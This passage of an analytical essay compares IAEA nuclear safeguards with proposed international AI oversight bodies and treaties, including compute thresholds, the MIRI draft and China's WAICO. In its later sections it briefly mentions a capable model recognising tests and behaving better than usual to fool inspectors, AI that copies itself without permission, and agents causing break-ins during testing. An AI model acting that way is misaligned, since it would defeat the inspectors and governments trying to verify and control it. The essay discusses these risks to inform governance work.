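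Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, since Baruch's plan let the Americans keep their bombs while inspectors toured the Soviet Union, and Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. The commission backed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

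In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal for an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy and check that they did not use the help to make weapons. The IAEA's Statute, which took effect in July 1957, follows that idea. It lets the agency apply safeguards (accounting, inspection and monitoring of nuclear material) to projects it assists and wherever a state asks for them. Joining the agency therefore does not by itself oblige a state to accept inspections.

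A Board of Governors from 35 countries runs the IAEA between the annual meetings of all its members. The outgoing Board names the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and adds the leading country of any region that the ten leave out. The full membership elects the other 22. Each governor has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, and no country has a veto. China and Russia have lost several votes over Iran.

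### What gives inspectors the right to enter

The legal duty to accept inspections came from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), and every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those other parties to accept safeguards and to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA on how the safeguards will work.

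*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, an IAEA document from the early 1970s, is the model for these comprehensive safeguards agreements. Under these agreements, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or anywhere else under its control. An inspector's authority at a reactor thus rests on the Statute, the NPT and that country's own agreement, and the state has consented to each.

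Safeguards resemble a financial audit. The state tells the agency what material it has and how each facility is designed. The operator keeps records of everything that arrives, leaves or stays. Inspectors then count fuel assemblies, weigh and sample material, check the seals and cameras they left last time, and compare the results with the operator's records.

An audit of declared material can miss what a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while passing its regular inspections. In 1997 the Board approved a model "additional protocol", which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each state decides whether to accept it. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in force in 2024, 137 had also accepted a protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency concluded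 that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

To decide how often to inspect, the IAEA needs to know how much missing nuclear material would matter. It calls this the "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which someone might be able to make a bomb. Its 2022 safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20% of that isotope. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that these figures are not the minimum a bomb requires, although people often take them for it, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium.

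The calculation also depends on time. The IAEA estimates that a state with plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form could make bomb components from it in seven to ten days, while starting from low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. Under its 2001 glossary, the agency aims to detect a diversion within one month for fresh weapons-usable material, three months if the material is in irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. A state starting with metal could therefore have the components ready before the next inspection. Inspectors also accept some chance of failure. They plan for a 90% chance of noticing missing material where they want a high probability of detection, and 20% where a low one is enough. Safeguards make cheating risky for a government, which is their only intended purpose.

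### The agency reports and others punish

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report violations to the Director General, who passes the reports to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the violation and "shall report the non-compliance" to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of equipment and material, and the General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights. These penalties have little effect on a country that built its programme without the agency's help. Stronger measures, such as an embargo, are up to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

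VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had more or less reported themselves. The cases of North Korea and Iran, which did not, show how the system performs against a determined government.

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Within months, inspectors' samples contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. A deal with Washington in 1994 froze the plutonium programme for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January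 2003 it again announced its withdrawal. The Board sent a second report that February. The Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and thirteen years after the first referral. The programme is still growing without IAEA oversight, according to Business Standard's *Nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, says IAEA chief* (2026).

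The inspectors did their job quickly in 1992, but nobody with the power to act on their findings was willing to accept the consequences of doing so.

The Security Council went further with Iran. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed several rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010, with Russia and China voting in favour. In July 2015, in return for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep only a small stock of it and admit inspectors to more places. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits, reaching 60% enrichment in 2021.

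On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, for failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Nineteen countries voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against and eleven abstained, according to MyJoyOnline. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants nine days after that. Before the strikes, the agency calculated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile since the strikes.

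A second war began in February 2026. On 9 September, fifteen months after its finding, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). In October the Council had to vote even to put the subject on its agenda, and did so 11 to 2 with Russia and China opposed, as Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reported. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Its inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

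Iran's complaints about the IAEA also deserve consideration, because other governments will remember them. In a note that Mehr, an Iranian news agency, published in September, Iran's mission in Vienna pointed out that the country's safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and complained that the Director General had not condemned attacks on facilities under safeguards. A government deciding whether to show inspectors its most valuable data centres could reasonably worry that it was drawing up a list of targets.

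### The same parts in an AI agency

| Part | Nuclear system | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Plutonium and uranium | Advanced AI chips and the compute they perform |
| Facility | Reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants | Large data centres, perhaps chip factories too |
| Threshold | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | An amount of training compute, or a result in a test for dangerous abilities |
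| Inspector | Agency staff who measure material and check records | Staff who check data centre records and test models |
| Referral | Board to Security Council | Board to Security Council, or to the parties themselves |
| Bargain | Help with nuclear energy, and a promise of disarmament | Access to chips and models, and assurance about other countries' systems |

Chips are the obvious candidate for the equivalent of nuclear material. A model's weights are closer to the finished weapon, but they are a computer file, so inspectors couldn't physically measure them as they do nuclear material. The equivalent of a nuclear facility would then be any data centre with enough chips to train a frontier model. There should be fewer of these than there are nuclear facilities under inspection. Yeni Şafak reports that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at about 1,400 nuclear facilities in 2025.

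The threshold is harder to adapt to AI. Suppose the agency chose 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. A data centre with 100,000 of them, running at 40% of that speed, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold after 29 days. An inspector who came once a month, as often as the IAEA's strictest goal suggests, might arrive after the run had finished. The data centre would reach a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. Either the agency would need equipment on site that reported continuously, or developers would have to declare a run before they started it.

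The eight-kilogram threshold for plutonium is based on the physics of building a bomb. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is only a rough sign that a model may be capable enough to deserve a closer look, because no particular harm begins at that level. The inspector's main work would be examining the models that cross it.

UK AISI and CAISI already employ people who do this work under voluntary agreements with developers. An AI agency could hire people like them and give them rights similar to those in the IAEA's Statute, which provides for access "at all times to all places and data" and to any person who handles the relevant material. But the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements limit routine visits to agreed points in a plant, and AI developers would surely press for similar limits.

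A referral to the Security Council would achieve little against the United States or China, since either could veto any action. The 2015 Iran deal included a way around a veto that AI negotiators might want to copy. If any party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran insists that the revived resolutions have no legal force, and Russia and China agree, so the effect of even a well-drafted trigger depends on what the large powers do afterwards.

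Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly because the NPT promised them nuclear technology for peaceful use, and partly because the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. An AI version of this bargain could offer most countries dependable access to advanced chips and models. That offer has become more attractive since June 2026. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts that the Trump administration used export controls that month to bar foreigners from Anthropic's best models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Two weeks later, the administration let about a hundred American institutions use one of the models again.

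China, by contrast, has capable models of its own, so offering it access to American ones would do little to persuade it. Offering more chips might, but chips are what the US government least wants to provide, and they would add to the computing power that the agency was meant to limit.

### Who wants such an agency

The idea entered AI politics in May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders wrote in a blog post that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They wanted an international authority to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits, and restrict how developers used the results. The IAEA itself can report that a nuclear plant's uranium is missing, but it cannot restrict how the plant operates or order it to close.

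UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June 2023 that he was favourable to the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. His advisory body on AI did not yet recommend an agency in its final report in September 2024, but accepted that governments might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a joint research centre and a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects.

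Sam Altman returned to the IAEA comparison in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). This time he spoke of an agency "for international coordination" that could "rapidly respond to changing circumstances", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*. The IAEA is an odd model for a rapid response, given what happened after it referred North Korea to the UN Security Council.

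At the Security Council in September, Altman argued more generally that rival countries had worked together over powerful new technologies before, as Mediafax reported in *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*. Dario Amodei asked the same meeting for stronger systems of evaluation and verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News, without saying that an agency should run them. A week earlier, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), a former president of Ireland and a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, argued that governments have managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI.

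The least ambitious proposal of 2026 for such an agency may be the most practical. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, complains that the UN deals with AI only once it reaches users and has nobody where companies develop it. He wants a standing technical presence at the frontier laboratories, like the IAEA's at nuclear plants. Britain and the United States already get some assurance from testing the models, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should go without it. Such a body could begin without a treaty if the companies gave permission, but it would have no legal right to stay if a company changed its mind.

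Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, opposed global control of AI in a July interview with the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, in which officials would work with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Russia's Rosatom. He is not a neutral judge, since comparisons with AI do little to help an agency that already has enough trouble. But he knows well how much the agency's work depends on the cooperation of those it inspects. The Trump administration would not accept even a weak agency at present.

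### Where the nuclear comparison holds

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would with plutonium. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control.

Nuclear weapons also depend on information that is easy to copy. A. Q. Khan, for example, sold centrifuge designs to several governments. The IAEA counts uranium and plutonium and has never tried to count designs, because a design is harmless without the material. Supporters of an AI agency would count chips for the same reason. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and most of them come from a few factories in Taiwan, where an agency could register each one.

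Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect. IAEA inspectors distinguish between material in "item form", such as fuel assemblies that they can identify individually, and "bulk" material, such as powder or liquid. With bulk material, measurement errors always leave some doubt about whether anything is missing. Chips are items, and each can carry its own serial number.

The argument for tracking chips is good for training but much weaker after a model has been trained. Every bomb requires kilograms of plutonium, but a developer needs a huge cluster of chips only once, to train the model. Running the trained model takes a small fraction of that hardware, and after the developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3, anyone who can rent a modest number of chips can use them. An agency that counted chips would therefore have to reach its verdict on a model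 before release.

Another difficulty is that the same chips can be used for harmless and dangerous purposes. Centrifuges can also produce either fuel for a power station or uranium for a bomb, but the level of enrichment indicates which. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs need about 90%, and a swab from the equipment can show how highly a plant has enriched its uranium. By contrast, a data centre that runs models for customers during the day could train a new model at night on the same machines. Even knowing that training had taken place would not be enough, since a model trained for ordinary programming may turn out to be good at breaking into computers.

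The usual proposal is to make developers declare their large training runs and submit the resulting models for testing. This is sensible, but the findings would be easier to dispute than those of nuclear inspections. An IAEA inspector can report how many kilograms of nuclear material are missing. An AI inspector might report that a model could probably help someone make a pathogen, and the developer would dispute the test and its interpretation. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, argues that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, would be an agent with objectives of its own. Governments have often hidden uranium from nuclear inspectors, but AI inspectors might also be deceived by the model itself, since a sufficiently capable one might recognise a test and behave better than usual. The article concludes that governments should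 ban the development of such systems. If its premise is right, there is reason to doubt that inspections alone would be enough.

Critics also point out that governments built the first bombs, while private companies build frontier AI. This seems to me the weakest objection, because the IAEA has inspected privately owned reactors and fuel plants in Japan, Germany and elsewhere for decades. The safeguards agreement binds the state, and the state requires the company to admit inspectors. The Statute forbids agency staff to disclose industrial secrets. Companies that have already agreed to outside tests may even welcome an international one because, as Accascina argues, it gives them a credential they can cite. However, AI models are unusually easy to steal. Unlike a reactor, a model worth billions of dollars could be copied and taken away by a rival's spy on the inspection staff. The agency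 would probably have to test models on the developer's own machines and never hold a copy.

A more serious worry is that a compute threshold would start going out of date as soon as it was adopted. The IAEA's significant quantities have not changed since 1980, because the physics of a bomb has not changed. But Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. If the threshold stayed fixed, more and more dangerous models would fall below it. Lowering it to cover them would also bring in more and more ordinary companies.

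An AI agency could be given the power to change the threshold. The IAEA has a similar power, since its Board can add new substances to the list of material under safeguards without amending the Statute. But under the comprehensive agreements, an addition applies to a state only after that state accepts it. Even the significant quantity, which the agency sets for itself, is hard to change. Moore calculates that halving the plutonium figure to 4 kg would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is chronically short of money, so members fight politically over any change. An AI agency would need a Board that could lower the threshold by majority vote, perhaps every year, with immediate effect for all members, which no large power has ever accepted in arms control.

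The hardest problem for the comparison is that the nuclear powers are largely exempt from inspection. The NPT requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers let the IAEA into some civilian facilities under voluntary agreements, but not into their weapons programmes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. The system works tolerably well because its main purpose was to stop more countries from getting the bomb, a goal the United States and the Soviet Union shared even in the worst years of the Cold War. The most dangerous AI work takes place in the United States and China, the two countries that would expect a similar exemption.

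Washington and Moscow did eventually inspect each other, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and later agreements on long-range missiles. The inspectors worked for the two governments, not the IAEA. Those treaties are a better guide than the NPT for limiting American and Chinese developers. An agency modelled on the IAEA could then oversee developers in other countries.

Washington and Beijing might one day favor that second part on its own, since it would keep frontier AI out of third countries and require little of either government. But it would send inspectors to places where hardly anyone trains frontier models, and leave oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek to their own governments.

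## What other international arrangements have been proposed?

An international body could check how well the United States and China supervise their own AI developers, even if both insisted on doing the supervising themselves. Other proposals go much further, up to a treaty under which the two countries would jointly ban large training runs. China has also founded an AI organisation, which has dozens of signatories and has little to do with restricting AI development.

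### Certification with market access

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) takes civil aviation as its main model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each country's aviation authority applies them. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but other governments can impose penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards, and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its authority does not. China accepts a foreign flight crew's licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's.

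An International AI Organization (IAIO) would do the same for AI. It would write minimum standards with national regulators, then certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that enact the standards and a regulator able to apply them. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of national licence: for models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent its chips to an unlicensed developer.

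Members would enforce the standards by barring products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A member that failed to apply these bans could lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem with sanctions, in which every government waits for another to bear the cost. Punishment would be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to persuade the others. They admit that the arrangement could collapse if one or two large markets left.

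The IAIO would not need powers granted by a treaty. Its standards could be soft law, while the licences and trade bans would be binding national law. The Financial Action Task Force, another of the models, works roughly like this. It has no founding treaty, but banks are wary of countries it lists as having weak controls on money laundering.

This arrangement would appeal to the United States and China because no international inspector would enter their laboratories. Their own regulators would examine the models, so the companies' secrets would stay in the country. Smaller countries that could not afford such a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them.

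The trade penalty would be weaker for AI than it is for aircraft, because a country can easily detect a foreign airline's landing but not which model wrote the software in an imported washing machine. Once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, a firm in a certified country can download them without importing any goods. The penalty would also be hard to use against the largest economies. If the IAIO refused to certify the United States, European governments would have to choose between enforcing the standards and keeping the American cloud services their own companies use.

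Trager and colleagues also acknowledged the difficulty of deciding who would run the organisation. The five permanent members of the Security Council all want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but their interests in AI diverge, and some might use the monitoring to learn about their rivals' best companies. Trager and colleagues suggested reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, or keeping the IAIO outside the UN.

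The proposal also assumed that the leading AI countries would soon license developers at home. The United States still has no federal law for licensing AI developers, so an IAIO founded today would have no American licensing system to certify. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

### A treaty to stop large training runs

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI did technical research on AI safety for two decades and began to turn towards policy in 2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a shorter draft, which would ban AI development above an agreed amount of compute and leave the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

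Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, supplied the missing institutions. They want to prevent the development of superintelligence, for decades if necessary, until researchers know how to make it safe. Their draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The main rules depend on compute:

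- A developer could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would report the run in advance and give inspectors supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Further training of an existing model would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

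This cap is well below the compute used to train today's frontier models. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow. Companies could keep running their existing models, but nobody could train a new one on R1's scale unless the treaty's technical body made an exception.

To make the cap enforceable, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low so that a large training run would be hard to hide. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. They would reach 10²² in 18 days, so a small run could still be hidden.

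Like any fixed compute threshold, the cap would allow increasingly capable models as training methods improved. The draft therefore also forbids research into better ways of training general models. Governments would have to punish such research, and American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do it.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, at first with only two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to every decision, and either could veto the technical body that tracks chips and proposes new thresholds. Other countries could join the treaty without getting a seat. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed to them, so if France or India joined, the United States and China could change its obligations without its consent.

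### How the draft treaty would be enforced

A government that suspected another of cheating would notify it and the Council. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Governments could also take such actions against countries that never joined the treaty, and all parties would promise not to retaliate against measured protective actions.

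A party could leave with twelve months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, it would have to remove or disable all its large chip clusters, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. The Senate would find this withdrawal clause hard to approve, because the United States would lose data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars if it left.

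Under the MIRI draft, a short-notice inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, and so does a finding that someone has broken the rules. The United States and China, where the danger is greatest, could therefore each block both against itself. Scher and colleagues took the idea of short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. With the MIRI draft's rules, the two governments would have to rely on their own intelligence services to watch each other, and on the threat that they might respond to what they found.

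The use of force also raises a legal problem. The UN Charter prevails over other treaties, and it permits force only in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51, on the ground that superintelligence could arrive too quickly for states to wait. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many governments deny that it covers a threat that has not materialised. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force in this way, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025, and that written limits are better than none. The Iranian case is not encouraging, though, because inspectors have been able to check little there since.

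Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets and deprive the world of useful AI. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave a superintelligent system under the control of one to ten people, or of no one.

That answer depends on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might come. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade any government, and that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A president who believed this would have a strong reason to make a deal with Beijing, but one who thought the danger remote would see a treaty that froze the country's most valuable industry and gave China a veto over its revival. Scher and colleagues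 say in their draft that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, and propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty in stages.

### A treaty that waits for a dangerous result

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a treaty that governments could sign before they agree on how great the danger is. Developers could continue to work above a compute threshold, but under strict oversight, and auditors would examine their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes (public bodies like UK AISI) could pause development if the risk turned out to be unacceptable.

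Suppose a company is training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and halfway through training the model becomes able to attack a power grid without help. The MIRI draft would not have allowed the company to start the run. A conditional treaty would have allowed it, so auditors would have to discover the ability and the institutes would then have to stop the run.

The choice between the two designs depends largely on whether tests reveal danger in time. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that once a model with such an ability exists, governments must control its use as well as its training. The break-ins of 2026 partly support this view, because the agents did the damage while companies were testing them. But a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop many harmless models, and everyone would lose the benefits of those models from the day the cap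 took effect.

A conditional treaty would be easier to sign, since a government that expects no danger gives up little by promising to react to it. It might be harder to keep, because after a dangerous test result the American institute would have to help stop an American company, perhaps while a Chinese competitor carried on. Negotiators could limit disagreement by specifying in the treaty which test results would trigger a pause, but they would then need to agree on the tests, which developers and governments still dispute.

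### A joint laboratory or a scientific panel

Some researchers have proposed that governments build advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where each member state has one vote in the governing council. An AI laboratory like this could decide what to research, whom to employ and which results to publish. It could pay for safety work that companies neglect, and give smaller countries access to models they could not afford to build.

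CERN had no authority to stop others from building colliders. The United States began building one larger than CERN's in Texas in the early 1990s, and Congress cancelled it for its own reasons. A joint AI laboratory would similarly add one more developer to the race unless its members also restricted the others.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work. The United States would have to shut down its own companies' frontier work and share the results of the joint project with rivals. Scher and colleagues also mention a jointly monitored project, but as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions many years from now.

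A scientific assessment body requires much less of governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reviews research and cannot limit anyone's emissions. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. António Guterres called the UN's AI panel "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). This panel reports without line-by-line approval from governments, so it can work faster, but they can ignore it more easily.

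Scientific advice has more force when a treaty provides for a decision based on it. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, expert panels regularly report on the science and the available substitutes. The parties can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party, including the United States and China. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to adjust a compute threshold. However, frontier AI has no substitute, whereas manufacturers were already developing substitutes for the few industrial chemicals that the Montreal Protocol dealt with.

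### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same event. The plan is a non-binding political declaration in 13 points. It supports the UN's role and calls for risk assessment, safety testing and sharing information about threats.

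Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the ceremony. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

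Signing did not yet bind these countries to the agreement. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* says China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify, and that WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. As of December 2026, WAICO has a headquarters city, a signed treaty and at least one ratification.

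WAICO's members are mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. It cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though national figures put the share of population closer to 40%. The list does not include the United States, India, Japan, Britain or any EU country.

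WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. According to SESEC, its three priorities are to help countries build AI capacity, to match those that need AI technology with those that supply it, and to support the UN. None would require a developer to do anything before or after training a model. The agreement refers to reducing risks and to safe and trustworthy AI, but SESEC's account of it mentions no inspections, licences or penalties.

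Xi Jinping presented WAICO on 17 July as China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same speech he promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. He also said China would improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported. China alone will decide how to carry out these commitments about its own law.

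Poorer countries have good reasons to join WAICO, which offers them training, cheap open models and a seat in an organisation that the United States does not dominate. Analysts cited in Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* see it as a Chinese bid to shape the rules and a counterweight to Pax Silica, an American-led group for secure supply chains in chips and AI. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will become a real forum or a way of spreading Chinese standards. WAICO has set no standards so far, but even if it only spreads Chinese ones, it could matter for safety, because a test that China demanded for models used in 37 other countries would affect many developers.

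### Red lines and calls to slow down

Other campaigners have asked governments to agree on limits for AI but left them to choose the institutions. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 public figures, including Yoshua Bengio, and over 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to back the agreement with strong enforcement. Their examples included control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without human permission.

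Red lines are easier to negotiate than compute limits, since a government can oppose self-copying AI without conceding anything about its own industry. But it is hard to prove that a particular model would cross a line. The EU already bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but governments have not reached the worldwide agreement that the signatories wanted, and the deadline is weeks away.

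A month later, tens of thousands of people signed a statement that went further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly to show what such a ban would look like as law.

In 2026 attention shifted to the speed of development. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

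These two pledges are the most concrete result of any call in this group, but they are soft law, and Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw them at any time. The companies would also struggle to coordinate a slowdown on their own, because competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking American competition law. Amodei's plan therefore needs government support before it can do much to slow development, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to limit the pace.

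The table ranks the proposals by the strictest measure each would allow. From least to most strict, these measures are reporting incidents, testing, licensing, capping compute and halting a project.

| Design | Who decides | Whom it would bind | Heaviest measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | The United States and China, by consensus | States that join, with force possible against others | Halt, plus a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft |
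| Exclusive joint laboratory | Member governments | All other developers in member states | Halt | Proposal |
| Conditional treaty | A network of AI safety institutes | States that join, and their developers | Halt, if audits find unacceptable risk | Proposal |
| Compute cap treaty of 2023 | States that join, later an agency | States that join, and their developers | Cap | Draft |
| Calls for pacing | Companies, then governments | Companies, at first only by pledge | Testing now, perhaps a cap later | Two company pledges |
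| Certification with market access | The IAIO certifies and member states restrict trade | Companies, through national law | License | Proposal |
| Red lines | Governments that negotiate the text | States that join | Bans on particular uses and abilities, which could require a halt | No agreement |
| Joint laboratory like CERN | Member governments | Only the laboratory | None | Proposal |
| Scientific assessment body | Scientists, sometimes with government approval | Nobody | None | UN panel at work |
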